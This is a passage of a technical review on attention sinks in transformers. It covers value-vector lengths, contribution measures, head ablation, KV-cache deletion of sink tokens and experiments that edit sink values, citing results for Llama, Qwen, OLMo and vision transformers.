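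They also followed the pattern through the training of OLMo-7B, an open model with published checkpoints. It has no BOS token, and in the same text both the first word and the full stop became sinks. In layer 24, the heads' combined attention to these tokens rose quickly early in training and then stayed between 0.9 and 1. The value vectors of all tokens shrank at first, but those of the sinks ended up far shorter than the rest, with much of the decline between steps 10,000 and 100,000. The timing alone does not show whether the rise in attention caused the drop in value size or the reverse.

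Gu and colleagues found that the first token's keys and values in Llama 3 8B are much shorter than average, even though massive activations make a sink's residual stream vector extremely long. The model rescales each vector before computing keys and values, so only its direction matters. The learned matrices then turn the sink's direction into a short value. The key still attracts attention because of its direction. Gu and colleagues measured the values before the output projection, which could in principle lengthen them again, but Guo and colleagues' result for the closely related Llama 3.1 makes that unlikely.

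Mudarisov, Burtsev and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention*, divided the length of the first token's value vector by the median length of the other value vectors in the same head for two Llama models, two Gemma models and Mistral 7B. The median ratio was between 0.05 and 0.30 in every model, so a typical sink value vector is roughly 3 to 20 times shorter than an ordinary one.

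In the four-token example, the BOS value has length 0.2 and the others have a median length of 4, a ratio of 0.05. If the ratio were 0.30, the BOS value would have length 1.2 and contribute 1.02, which is 61% of the summed lengths instead of 21%. The sink would then be the largest contributor, even though its value is less than a third as long as a typical one.

The first token often seems to contribute more to a head's output than any other single token. For each head and each position, Mudarisov and colleagues looked for the token with the largest product of attention weight and value length. This was most often the first token in about 51% of the heads in Gemma 7B and 60% in Llama 3.2 1B. In the other three models, the most common type of head was one in which neither the first token nor the current one had the largest product most often. Even where the first token has the largest product,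 hundreds of smaller contributions in a text of a thousand tokens can add up to more. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with treating attention to the first token as if it added nothing.

Other sinks have value vectors with ordinary or larger norms, and *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that such a sink can dominate a head's output at many positions.

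### Direction and cancellation

Lengths also leave out direction. Suppose the four contributions in the example lie along one line, with those of BOS and "drinks" pointing one way and those of "she" and "tea" pointing the other. The contributions of the three words nearly cancel, leaving 0.35 − 0.20 − 0.09 = 0.06. BOS adds 0.17, for an output of 0.23. BOS therefore accounts for 21% of the summed lengths but 74% of what the head adds to the residual stream.

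Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, propose a measure that takes this into account. It is the signed share of the output that each token supplies in the output's own direction:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{y_i \cdot a_{ij} f(x_j)}{\lVert y_i \rVert^2} = a_{ij}\, \frac{\lVert f(x_j) \rVert}{\lVert y_i \rVert}\, \cos\left(y_i, f(x_j)\right)$$

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The shares sum to 1, but each can be negative or greater than 1. In the example, they are 0.74 for BOS, 1.52 for "drinks", −0.87 for "she" and −0.39 for "tea".

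To compare measures, they ranked the tokens in each layer by importance, set the values of the top or bottom tokens to zero and recorded the change in perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Across four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, their measure identified the important tokens best and raw attention weights did worst. Weight times length fell in between, so it improves on a heatmap but misses something that affects predictions. The main comparison left sink tokens in place because deleting them skewed the results, so it supports their measure more for ordinary words than for sinks.

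For the first token, length adds little to what attention weight explains. In Llama 3.1 8B, Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested how much of the variation in the contribution weights each combination of factors explains, using the version of those weights that compares each token with the output of the whole layer. For the first token, attention weight alone explained 8% of the variation, weight times length explained 16%, and length times cosine explained 73%. For the other tokens, weight alone explained 45% and weight times length explained 58%. These figures show that a norm-based analysis can be a poor guide to how much of the output a sink supplies. They don't show that direction matters for the model's predictions, because they partly follow from the definition of the measure, which contains the cosine.

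The sink's value vector also points in a fairly consistent direction. In Llama 3.1 8B, it has a cosine similarity of about −0.2 with the value vectors of other tokens, which have a cosine similarity of about 0.2 with each other. Mudarisov and colleagues found median cosines between −0.1 and −0.2 for the sink in all five of their models. Both groups conclude that the sink takes up leftover attention weight in the row and that its small value vector also subtracts something from what the other tokens add.

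The effect on the output can be worked out. Let $s$ be the sink's value after the output projection, $r$ the weighted average of the other values, and $\alpha$ the weight on the sink. The head's output is $\alpha s + (1-\alpha) r$, and its length is smallest at

$$\alpha^* = \frac{\lVert r \rVert^2 - s \cdot r}{\lVert s - r \rVert^2}$$

This is below 1 unless the sink's value vector points strongly in the same direction as the others. Suppose the sink's value has length 1 and the others have length 4, with cosines of −0.2 between the sink and the others and 0.2 among the others, as above. If the head spreads the rest of its attention evenly over many tokens, the output is shortest when the sink gets 69% of the attention. Its length is then 0.66, compared with 1 when the sink gets all the attention. If the sink's value were at right angles to the others, the minimum length would be 0.87, with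 76% of the attention on the sink.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone observed this kind of curve in a head of Llama 3.1 8B, where the output was shortest at a sink weight well below 1. A head with the darkest possible stripe is therefore not necessarily the most inactive. The two researchers suggest that the opposition is useful because many small weights on ordinary words add up to a drift in the direction their values share, and the sink's value cancels part of it. On this view, the sink's value helps a head do nothing through its direction as well as its small size.

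### Small contributions that add up

A short vector from one head can matter if other heads add similar ones. If each of the 12 heads in a BERT layer adds a vector of length 0.17 from [SEP], the total has length 2.04 when they all point the same way and 0.59 when they are all at right angles. Kobayashi and colleagues therefore also define a version of their measure that sums a token's vectors across all heads before taking the length. In a translation model, this version also matched words to their translations better than attention weights did.

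Even this version doesn't account for later layers. A later layer may be very sensitive to one direction in the residual stream and insensitive to another, so two vectors of the same length added to the stream can have very different effects on the prediction. Gradients reflect this sensitivity, but only for small changes.

The effect of larger changes has to be measured by experiment. Cunningham and Muça Cirone gradually shrank the first token's value vector to zero in layers 2 to 30 of Llama 3.1 8B, using 128 web texts of 1,024 tokens. Perplexity rose steadily as the vector shrank, so the sink's values are not negligible across the whole model. The effect in each head could still be tiny, because the experiment changed nearly every layer at once.

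## Experiments that remove heads or remove the sink token

Researchers can test what a head contributes by ablating it, which means setting its output to zero and running the model again. Ablating a head that attends to a sink often has little effect, as expected if the head performs a no-op. Yet deleting the sink token itself can ruin a model's predictions. Sok and colleagues describe this contrast in models trained with a BOS token, where many of the heads that attend to BOS seem expendable.

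### Twelve scores for inactive heads

Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, point out that attending to a sink is only one way for a head to produce a small output. A head could also divide its attention among several tokens with short value vectors, or have short value vectors everywhere. They therefore compared six scores:

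| Score | A head looks inactive if the score is |
|---|---|
| Average attention to the first token | high |
| Average entropy of the rows (how widely each position spreads its attention) | low |
| Length of the first token's value vector | low |
| Average length of all value vectors | low |
| Length of the head's output at the last token | low |
| Average length of the head's output over all tokens | low |

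Raw lengths vary a lot between layers. In Llama 3.2 3B, a value length of 1 can be the largest in the first layer and the smallest in the last. Each score therefore has a second version, divided by the average for the heads in the same layer, which makes 12 scores in all.

They tested the scores on 14 models from the Llama, OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5 families, using MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. For each question, they computed the scores from that question's prompt and zeroed every head whose score was beyond a threshold, so the removed heads could differ between questions. They then looked for the largest share of heads they could remove while keeping a model's accuracy within 1% of the original.

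| Model | Heads removed by first-token attention | Heads removed by the best other score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.6% | 17.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 1.0% | 11.0% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.4% | 8.3% |
| OLMo-2 7B Instruct | 1.5% | 19.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.3% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 11.0% | 9.9% |
| Average of all 14 models | 4.6% | 12.2% |

On average, over 12% of a model's heads could be removed. Choosing heads by their first-token attention identified less than two fifths as many, a gap of 7.6 percentage points. The best score for 8 of the 14 models was the average length of a head's output vector relative to the rest of its layer, and this score ranked among the top three for 13.

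The last column shows the best of eleven scores for each model, chosen and tested on the same questions, which slightly favours the new scores. This explains little of the gap. In three models for which Sandoval-Segura and colleagues report relative output length on its own, using it to choose heads allowed 8.6% to be removed on average, compared with 2.6% for first-token attention. They measured outputs before the output projection, but measuring them afterwards gave a similar 8.3%.

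Heads with small outputs are the safest to remove, which is not very surprising because removing them changes the residual stream the least. They are rarely the heads with the strongest sinks. In Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers set each score to select about a tenth of the heads. Apart from the layer-adjusted version of first-token attention, no other score shared more than 19% of its selected heads with first-token attention, compared with about 10% expected by chance.

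The first-token attention measure did especially badly on OLMo-2, partly because these models often have a second sink later in the text. Qwen2.5 7B tends to use the second token as its sink instead of the first. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* acknowledges that its own first-token measure has the same problem, since punctuation can also become a local sink. It suggests searching for tokens that have a high attention weight and a short value vector.

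The score is also unstable across tasks. To select 15% of the heads in OLMo-2 7B Instruct, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues needed a threshold of 0.27 on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, but only 0.08 on MMLU. Many of the heads selected on MMLU must therefore give the first token less than a tenth of their attention, so zeroing them reveals little about sinks. When they selected heads by relative output length instead, the threshold stayed between 0.44 and 0.47 on PIQA, MMLU and WinoGrande, a test of pronoun reference.

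The share of removable heads also depends on the test, averaging 21% on PIQA and 14% on WinoGrande. All three tests are multiple-choice and are scored by comparing the probabilities the model gives to a few fixed answers, so a model can become noticeably worse at predicting text without changing its choice. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues did not test longer generated answers. They expect that wrongly removing a single head there could spoil the rest of the answer.

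### A head that is dormant on Wikipedia and active on code

Guo and colleagues found that the activity of one head in Llama 2 7B (layer 16, head 25, counting from zero) depends on the type of text. On Wikipedia articles, the head attends mostly to the first token, and zeroing it hardly changes the model's loss. On code from GitHub, the first-token stripe in its heatmap disappears, and zeroing the head makes the model's predictions much worse.

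Anyone who tested head 25 only on Wikipedia would reasonably have concluded that the model could do without it. Head 28 in the same layer shows roughly the opposite pattern and is more active on Wikipedia than on GitHub. Head 20 is dormant on some inputs and active on others, but Guo and colleagues saw no difference between the two sources. They chose head 25 as their main example because the condition that activates it was easy to describe, so most heads probably don't divide as neatly by subject.

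This matters for the 12% reported by Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, who chose which heads to remove separately for each question. The 12% is an average over questions, and the set of heads that could be removed permanently may be smaller.

### Permanently removing the heads with the strongest sinks

*Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers* (2026) calls removal the dominant approach to heads that attend mostly to BOS. To develop a removal method, Sok and colleagues first zeroed heads one at a time in Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 4B. Zeroing heads with high attention to BOS had almost no effect on MMLU accuracy, while zeroing other heads had more varied effects, including some clear drops.

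Single ablations are weak evidence that a head is idle, though. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, and a model can often compensate for the loss of one. In Gemma and Qwen, removing heads from the early layers also had little effect, even though those heads attended little to BOS.

Sok and colleagues then ranked the heads by their attention to BOS and permanently zeroed the top of the list, leaving the first and last layers alone. After they had removed an eighth of the heads, the results were:

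| Model | Average on eight multiple-choice tests | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Accuracy on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.3% → 66.9% | 7.7 → 11.2 | 49% → 45% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 64.8% → 64.1% | 10.2 → 11.3 | 39% → 26% |
| Qwen3 4B | 64.9% → 64.3% | 17.3 → 19.9 | 86% → 32% |

Removing these heads hurt Qwen3 4B much more on GSM8K than on the multiple-choice tests, which alone would suggest that the heads are redundant. GSM8K consists of school maths problems that the model must solve step by step. Errors in one step carry over to the next, so a small loss at each token may add up to a wrong answer. Perplexity also rose by almost half in Llama, although its multiple-choice average fell by only 0.4 points.

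The method still kept more maths ability than two common alternatives, which choose what to remove by the size of weights or activations. With the better of these, Qwen3 4B scored 19% on GSM8K. Attention to BOS therefore helps identify heads that matter less, but it does not show that they do nothing.

Sok and colleagues' results also fit those of Sandoval-Segura and colleagues fairly well. Sandoval-Segura's group used first-token attention to choose which heads to remove from Llama 3.1 8B, and could remove 8.6% of them before MMLU accuracy fell by more than 1%. When Sok's group removed 12.5%, accuracy fell from 65.3% to 63.4%.

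### Similar sinks with opposite effects

Yoo, Jang and Chung (2026), in *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs*, found single heads that mattered despite strong sinks. They studied Qwen2.5-Omni, a language model that also takes in video and audio, on a benchmark that checks whether sound misleads it about the picture or the picture misleads it about the sound. The table has four of the heads they zeroed one at a time:

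| Head | Attention to the sink | Change on sound-misleads-picture questions | Change on picture-misleads-sound questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 15, head 3 | 0.76 | +0.88% | +0.48% |
| Layer 18, head 12 | 0.66 | +0.26% | +0.87% |
| Layer 24, head 10 | 0.78 | −3.43% | −0.48% |
| Layer 16, head 14 | 0.88 | −2.55% | −0.13% |

Layer 15's head 3 and layer 24's head 10 attend to the sink almost equally, but the model improved without one and got worse without the other. With so many heads to test, some gains of under 1% could be chance. A 3.4% drop from removing a single head is harder to attribute to chance, and it contradicts the idea that any head with a strong sink is idle.

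Yoo and colleagues take this as a sign that the sink's value vector is useful to the model. That is possible, but a simpler explanation is that the model needed what the head collected from other tokens, and the ablation can't distinguish the two. A head that gives 0.78 of its attention to the sink still has 0.22 for other tokens. If the sink's value vector is a tenth as long as theirs, it contributes 0.078 to the summed lengths and they contribute 0.22, nearly three times as much. Separating the two explanations requires editing the sink's value vector while leaving the rest of the head intact.

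### Why sink rates are so much higher than the share of removable heads

Gu and colleagues found a sink in 99% of the heads in Llama 3 8B. In the MMLU experiment on the closely related Llama 3.1 8B, the best score for choosing which heads to remove allowed the removal of 17%. If every head with a sink did nothing, almost all the heads could be removed without harming the model's performance.

Part of the gap arises because the 99% figure uses a low threshold of 0.3. At Barbero and colleagues' threshold of 0.8, the rate for Llama 3.1 8B was 46%.

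The length of the text also affects how many heads pass the first-token threshold. Gu and colleagues used 64 tokens, while MMLU prompts with five worked examples have about 3,000. In Qwen2.5 7B, a few heads give the first token over 0.8 of their attention on web pages of mixed length, but essentially none do on MMLU. When Sandoval-Segura and colleagues gave OLMo-2 7B Instruct longer and longer pieces of three texts, fewer heads passed the threshold. The share of heads with small outputs fluctuated at first and then settled.

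Averages also hide the positions where a head is active. Suppose a head gives the sink 0.97 of its attention at 95 of 100 positions, and 0.05 at the other five, where it links a direct object to its verb. Its average is 0.92, which passes even a strict threshold, but zeroing the head removes all five links. In these experiments, a head was safe to remove only if it was dispensable at every position.

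Finally, small vectors from several hundred heads can add up, so heads that seem negligible one at a time may matter together.

The 12% is therefore an estimate of the share of heads a model can lose at once for a whole prompt. The share of heads that perform a no-op at any given position could be much higher, and ablating whole heads can't measure that share.

### Deleting the first tokens

While a model generates text, it stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them. The cache grows with the text. An obvious way to limit it is window attention, which keeps only the most recent tokens.

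Xiao and colleagues tested the effect of removing the first tokens from the cache of Llama 2 13B, using a book of 65,000 tokens. When the cache held only the latest 1,024 tokens, the model's perplexity was 5,158, roughly the uncertainty of choosing among 5,158 equally likely tokens. When it held the first four tokens of the book and the latest 1,020, perplexity was 5.40. Both caches held 1,024 tokens, so the improvement required no extra memory.

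They then replaced the first four tokens with line breaks, and perplexity was 5.60, so the meaning of the original words mattered little. Line breaks make this test slightly favourable, because they often become sinks even in the middle of a text. But Sun and colleagues' experiments suggest that almost any token would have developed massive activations in the first position.

The effect of deleting the first tokens varied widely between models. Xiao and colleagues measured perplexity on 400,000 tokens of books, with a cache of 4,096 tokens for Llama 2 7B and 2,048 for the others:

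| Model | No first tokens kept | One kept | Two kept | Four kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 3,360 | 11.88 | 10.51 | 9.59 |
| MPT-7B | 460 | 14.99 | 15.00 | 14.99 |
| Pythia-12B | 21.62 | 11.95 | 12.09 | 12.09 |
| Falcon-7B | 17.90 | 12.12 | 12.12 | 12.12 |

Removing the first four tokens made perplexity 350 times higher in Llama 2 7B, but only about 1.5 times higher in Falcon. Xiao and colleagues say that window attention collapses in general, which fits the Llama and MPT results much better than the Falcon and Pythia results. Keeping only the first token worked as well as keeping all four in every model except Llama 2 7B.

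A program can also run the model on the recent tokens from scratch each time it generates a new one, instead of reusing stored keys and values. This is slow, but perplexity stays about as low as when the cache keeps the first four tokens, even though the model no longer sees those four tokens.

The difference is probably that a fresh run gives the window a new first token, which can become a sink. In the ordinary cache, the oldest remaining token still has the key and value the model computed when it was in the middle of the text. Moving it to the front doesn't turn that key into a sink's key. The models seem to need a sink, but it doesn't have to be a particular word.

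### What deletion does to the other weights

Xiao and colleagues explain the collapse by the softmax. Removing a sink takes away most of the denominator, so the weights of all the other tokens rise. Write $a_s$ for the sink's weight and $a_j$ for the weight of another token. *PeekKV* (2026), which proposes a way of shrinking the cache, derives the new weight exactly. The exponential for each remaining token stays the same, because neither the query nor its key has changed, and only the sink's term leaves the denominator. Each remaining weight therefore becomes

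$$a'_j = \frac{a_j}{1-a_s}$$

In the earlier sequence BOS, "green", "tea", the head at "tea" might give these tokens weights of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04. Removing BOS would shrink the softmax denominator to a tenth of its size and raise the weights of "green" and "tea" to 0.60 and 0.40. Their ratio would still be 3 to 2, but each token would contribute ten times as much to the head's output.

Gu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Gating Mechanism of KV Cache Eviction*, stress that setting a token's value vector to zero is a different operation. It removes what the token contributes but leaves its key in the softmax, so the other weights stay where they were. The example shows how much this matters. Let the values of "green" and "tea" be (3, 1) and (−1, 2), as before, and let the BOS value be exactly zero:

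| Intervention | Head's output at "tea" | Length of the change |
|---|---|---|
| None | (0.14, 0.14) | 0 |
| Set the BOS value to zero | (0.14, 0.14) | 0 |
| Set the whole head's output to zero | (0, 0) | 0.20 |
| Delete BOS from the cache | (1.40, 1.40) | 1.78 |

Ablating the head removes the short vector it adds while BOS is present. Deleting BOS makes the same head add a vector ten times as long, so the output changes nine times as much as it does under ablation. The two experiments are compatible because the head has a large effect only when the sink is missing.

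*DropKV* (2026), another method for shrinking the cache, gives a formula that also covers sinks with a nonzero value. If $o$ is the head's original output and $v_s$ the sink's value vector, deleting the sink changes the output by

$$\Delta = \frac{a_s}{1-a_s}\,(o - v_s)$$

With $a_s = 0.9$ and $v_s = 0$, this is $9o$, as in the example. The fraction grows quickly as the sink's attention weight increases. Deletion doubles the other contributions when the sink has half the attention, and multiplies them by about 33 when it has 0.97. When the sink's value vector is close to zero, the heads closest to a no-op can therefore be the ones that deletion changes most.

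Deleting the sink token also affects far more of the model than a typical ablation, because it changes every head that attended to the sink, in every layer and for every token generated afterwards. Each layer receives a residual stream that earlier layers have altered, so the errors can build up.

A collapse after deletion is therefore poor evidence that the sink token carries information the model needs, because we would also expect a collapse if the sink mainly served to keep the head's output small. The collapse doesn't prove this second explanation either, because deletion removes the sink's value vector as well as its share of the attention.

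### Moving attention away without deleting the token

Yoo and colleagues left the sink token in place but set the largest entry of its key vector to zero in Qwen2.5-Omni and SALMONN2+, two models that handle video and audio. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the stripe mostly disappeared from the heatmaps, and the attention moved to other tokens.

Accuracy on one set of video questions fell from 54% to 49% in Qwen2.5-Omni and from 52% to 38% in SALMONN2+. Yoo and colleagues conclude that sink keys carry meaningful information despite being short. A simpler reading, based on the softmax, is that the key serves to attract attention, and when it fails to do so, the other tokens' contributions grow as they do after deletion. The model still has the sink's value vector but hardly uses it.

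### When deletion does little harm

We can calculate how deleting a sink enlarges the other contributions, but not how much it will harm the model's performance. In *Attention Sinks in Diffusion Language Models*, Rulli, Petruzzi and colleagues (2025) studied three models that start with fully masked text and fill it in over many steps, with every position able to attend to every other. These models also have sinks, which often move from one step to the next. Blocking attention to the sinks made the models' answers only slightly worse, whereas models that generate text from left to right are very sensitive to it.

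The softmax works the same way in both kinds of model, so something else must limit the damage. Rulli and colleagues point to these models' lack of a causal mask and to their decoding method, which fills in only the tokens predicted with the most confidence at each step.

Having several sinks may also help a model tolerate the loss of one. Suppose a head gives 0.45 of its attention to each of two sinks and 0.10 to everything else. If one sink is removed, the other's weight rises to 0.82 and the ordinary tokens' share rises to 0.18. That share grows 1.8 times, whereas it would grow tenfold if a single sink had held the full 0.90. One of the three models, LLaDA-8B, has several sinks in many of its earlier layers, though this protects it only if some of them remain after the masking. The same effect could explain why Falcon and Pythia lost so little in the window experiment, if full stops or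 line breaks in their caches were already serving as sinks.

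## Experiments on what a sink's value vector does

Deleting a sink removes its value vector from the head's output and also increases the attention on other tokens. To isolate the value vector's effect, researchers can edit the vector while keeping every attention weight fixed. Three readings of sinks predict different results. On the no-op reading, the value vector is close to zero and adds almost nothing. On the constant-bias reading, it adds a useful vector that is the same for every text. On the message reading, it adds a vector that depends on the text, such as a summary of the topic.

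| Change to the sink's value vector | No-op | Constant bias | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set it to zero | Little effect | Harm | Harm |
| Replace it with the sink's value from another text | Little effect | Little effect | Harm |
| Replace it with an ordinary token's value | Harm | Harm | Harm |

### Why BOS can't carry a message about the text

In a model with a causal mask, the first token attends only to itself, so its vector after every layer depends only on the token and its position. A BOS token therefore has the same value vector in a given head whatever text follows it, and swapping that vector between two texts changes nothing. This means the BOS value vector can't carry information about the text. In a model without a BOS token, the first word's value vector can carry that word's identity but nothing about the rest of the text.

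The head's output can still vary, because each position gives the sink a different weight. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* notes that when the sink's value is close to zero, one minus the sink's weight acts as a gate that scales what the head collects from other tokens. If the value is larger, a later layer could in principle detect how much of it the head added, and so whether the head found anything relevant. That information comes from the attending position, though, not from BOS.

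Full stops and newlines later in a sequence can attend to earlier text, so they could carry information from it. [CLS] and [SEP] in BERT could also do this, because BERT has no causal mask.

### No-op and broadcast sinks

Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) explain how to tell these possibilities apart in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*. They call a token an $\epsilon$-sink for a set of positions if every position in the set gives that token at least $1-\epsilon$ of its attention. They describe two mechanisms that would produce the same stripe in a heatmap. In an "adaptive NOP", named after the processor instruction that does nothing, a head attends to the sink when it has nothing to add, and the sink's value is negligible. In a broadcast, the sink's value is not negligible, and the head adds roughly the same vector to every position that attends to the sink. A broadcast can be a constant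 bias or a message.

A strong sink in a no-op head must have a short value vector. Suppose the head's output has length at most $\delta$ at the positions in question, and the longest value vector in the head has length $V_{\max}$. Fesser and colleagues prove that

$$\lVert v_s \rVert \le \frac{\delta + \epsilon V_{\max}}{1-\epsilon}$$

The sink contributes at least $(1-\epsilon)\lVert v_s \rVert$ to the output, and the other tokens together contribute at most $\epsilon V_{\max}$. If the output is short, the other tokens must cancel most of the sink's contribution, which they can do only if that contribution is small. With $\delta = 0.1$ and $V_{\max} = 4$, the limits are:

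| Attention to the sink at every position | Longest possible sink value |
|---|---|
| At least 0.99 | 0.14 |
| At least 0.95 | 0.32 |
| At least 0.70 | 1.86 |
| At least 0.30 | 9.67 |

The last limit is longer than any value vector in the head, so every value vector is within it. In many counts, a head has a sink if its average attention to the token exceeds 0.3. At that level, a head could produce a small output even if the sink's value vector had ordinary length, because the weighted value vectors could cancel.

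A broadcasting sink instead gets almost all the attention and makes the head's outputs at different positions nearly multiples of its value vector. For example, a sink with value (5, 0) and attention weights of 0.90, 0.95 and 1.00 contributes (4.5, 0), (4.75, 0) and (5, 0), which are the rows of a rank-one matrix. Real outputs are never exactly proportional, so Fesser and colleagues use the stable rank, the sum of the output matrix's squared entries divided by the square of its largest singular value. It is 1 when all the rows are multiples of one vector and higher otherwise. They classify a sink as broadcast-like if its value vector has ordinary length and the stable rank is close to 1.

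### Two toy tasks

To check these signatures, Fesser and colleagues trained small models on tasks that require one mechanism or the other. In the no-op task, a single head processes 32 random vectors. It must leave the vector unchanged at some positions and cancel it completely at others. A fixed token at position 0 can serve as a sink.

After training, the positions that needed a no-op gave token 0 over 99% of their attention, and the others gave it about 1%. The sink's value, measured after the output projection, was about 125 times shorter than an ordinary one (0.063 against 7.87). Fesser and colleagues then edited the model:

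| Change | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.019 |
| Set the sink's value to zero | 0.019 |
| Use the sink's value from another sequence | 0.019 |
| Use an ordinary value from another sequence | 0.500 |
| Block attention to the sink and rescale the other weights | 0.144 |

Swapping the sink's value vector between sequences couldn't have changed anything, because token 0 is the same in every sequence. Replacing the sink's value vector with an ordinary one shows that the attention weights can transmit a large vector, so the head's output is normally small because the sink's value vector is small.

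In the broadcast task, a two-layer model must find the vector that points furthest in a fixed direction and add a rotated copy of it to every position. The position of this source vector varies between sequences. In both layers of the trained model, the source received over 92% of the attention on average. Setting its value vector to zero in the first layer raised the error from 0.05 to 4.37, and doing so in the second layer raised it to 3.07.

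Fesser and colleagues then replaced the source's value with the one from another sequence and checked whether the model broadcast the other sequence's vector. In the second layer it mostly did, and the error against the new target fell from 1.91 to 0.23. Swapping in an ordinary value from the other sequence changed the output about as much but left the error at 2.12. In the first layer, swapping the source values reduced the error only to 1.87, even though zeroing the value there had done more damage than in the second. Harm from zeroing a value is therefore weak evidence that the value carries the broadcast vector.

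### Tests on vision transformers

All the pretrained models that Fesser and colleagues tested are vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. In DINOv2-G, a large vision transformer, the sinks formed two groups. Sinks in the early and middle layers mostly had value vectors less than a fifth as long as those of ordinary tokens, while sinks in deeper layers had value vectors of ordinary length and outputs with a stable rank of about 1.

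The researchers edited sinks from both groups and measured the change in the patches' final vectors. For the no-op-like sinks, it made little difference whether they set the value to zero, used the head's average sink value or took the value from another image. Inserting an ordinary value or blocking attention to the sink changed the patches' final vectors much more.

Zeroing the value of a broadcast-like sink changed the final vectors substantially, so these sinks contribute something. Replacing the value with the head's average sink value, or with the sink's value from another image, had a much smaller effect than replacing it with an ordinary value. Fesser and colleagues conclude that these heads broadcast largely the same thing for every image. That fits a constant bias better than an image-specific message, although the models have no causal mask, so a sink could collect information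 about the whole image.

The bound and the rank argument follow from the arithmetic of attention, so they also hold for language models. The existence of broadcast-like sinks in vision models is much weaker evidence about language models, because vision sinks differ in position and in what they can attend to, and can be far rarer. In one vision transformer they trained, Fesser and colleagues found an average of 0.45 sinks per image across 368 heads, using a fairly strict rule. In many language models, most heads have a sink.

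Value lengths also suggest that no-ops are more common in language models. Fesser and colleagues count a sink as no-op-like if its value vector's length is at most 0.2 times the average length of the others, and as broadcast-like if it is at least 0.5 times that average. In the five language models that Mudarisov and colleagues measured, the median ratio for the first token was between 0.05 and 0.30. By these cutoffs, a typical first-token sink is no-op-like or falls between the two types.

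### The case for a constant bias

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, argue that sinks supply a constant bias. They are a different group from the Sun and colleagues who put every vocabulary token in the first position. In Llama 2 7B, Sun, Chen and colleagues found massive activations in only two coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or newline. The largest averaged 2,557 over 100 texts, with a standard deviation of 141, so it hardly depended on the text.

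They then changed these few numbers in the layer where they first appear:

| Change | Perplexity, 7B | Accuracy, 7B | Perplexity, 13B | Accuracy, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.47 | 69.0% | 4.88 | 71.9% |
| Set to zero | Infinite | 36.8% | 5,729 | 37.5% |
| Set to their average over many texts | 5.47 | 68.9% | 4.88 | 71.9% |

The perplexities are for Wikipedia text, and the accuracies are averages over five question-answering tests. Zeroing the same number of entries of typical size had no effect.

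Replacing the massive activations with their averages removed all the variation between texts and did no harm, which is strong evidence that these coordinates don't carry information about the particular text. The model's collapse when they are set to zero is weaker evidence that they supply a useful bias. Massive activations shape the sink's key as well as its value, so zeroing them probably stops heads from attending to the sink. The contributions of the other tokens then grow, as they do when the sink is deleted, and the model could collapse even if the sink's value were zero.

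Sun and colleagues also split the attention output in Llama 2 7B into the part from the sinks' values and the part from all other tokens' values. For the text "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", the sinks were "Summer" and the first full stop. Their part was nearly identical at every position, and it looked similar for other texts.

Two different tokens can supply the same value vector because the model rescales the residual stream before computing values. The two massive entries, about 2,557 and −1,507, have a combined length of roughly 2,970. If the other 4,094 entries had the median size of 0.2, their combined length would be about 13. After rescaling, any information about the sentence stored at a full stop would make up less than half a percent of the vector's length, though the learned matrices could amplify it.

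Sun and colleagues found similar constancy in vision transformers with registers, which are extra input tokens for storing global information. They replaced every register's vector in every layer with its average over 10,000 images, and classification accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points. The registers could carry information specific to each image, but the models classified images about as well without it.

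A sink's contribution can be constant without being useful, since a value vector of almost no length also adds nearly the same thing everywhere. Replacing the value vector with an average therefore can't distinguish a no-op from a bias, but setting it to zero while leaving the key unchanged can.

### Zeroing the first token's value in language models

*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* reports this test on two text-only models with causal masks, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B. The researchers zeroed the first token's value vector either in every head or only in heads that gave that token over 0.75 of their attention on average.

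| Model | Heads changed | MMLU | HellaSwag | GSM8K | Average of nine tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 75.4 | 75.0 | 87.6 | 70.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | All | 50.3 | 61.0 | 87.6 | 64.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Strong sinks only | 75.5 | 76.3 | 87.9 | 70.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | None | 79.1 | 78.8 | 82.4 | 66.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | All | 74.7 | 75.8 | 81.7 | 65.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | Strong sinks only | 79.1 | 79.8 | 81.8 | 67.1 |

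Removing the sink's value in heads with strong sinks did no measurable harm, as the no-op reading predicts. Sok and colleagues found that Qwen3 4B lost most of its accuracy on GSM8K without its strongest sink heads, but in the 8B model, zeroing only the sink's value in such heads left GSM8K accuracy unchanged. The models and the choice of heads differ, but the contrast suggests that such heads matter because of what they collect from other tokens.

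Zeroing the first token's value in all heads lowered Qwen3-8B's scores by 25 points on MMLU and 14 on HellaSwag, a loss that is hard to accept as negligible, as the paper describes it. The value evidently matters in heads that attend to the first token less. Some of those heads may be in the earliest layers, where the first token doesn't have massive activations yet and its value may still be of ordinary length. That probably isn't the whole explanation, because Cunningham and Muça Cirone didn't change the first two layers of Llama 3.1 8B, and perplexity still rose as they shrank the first token's values in later layers.

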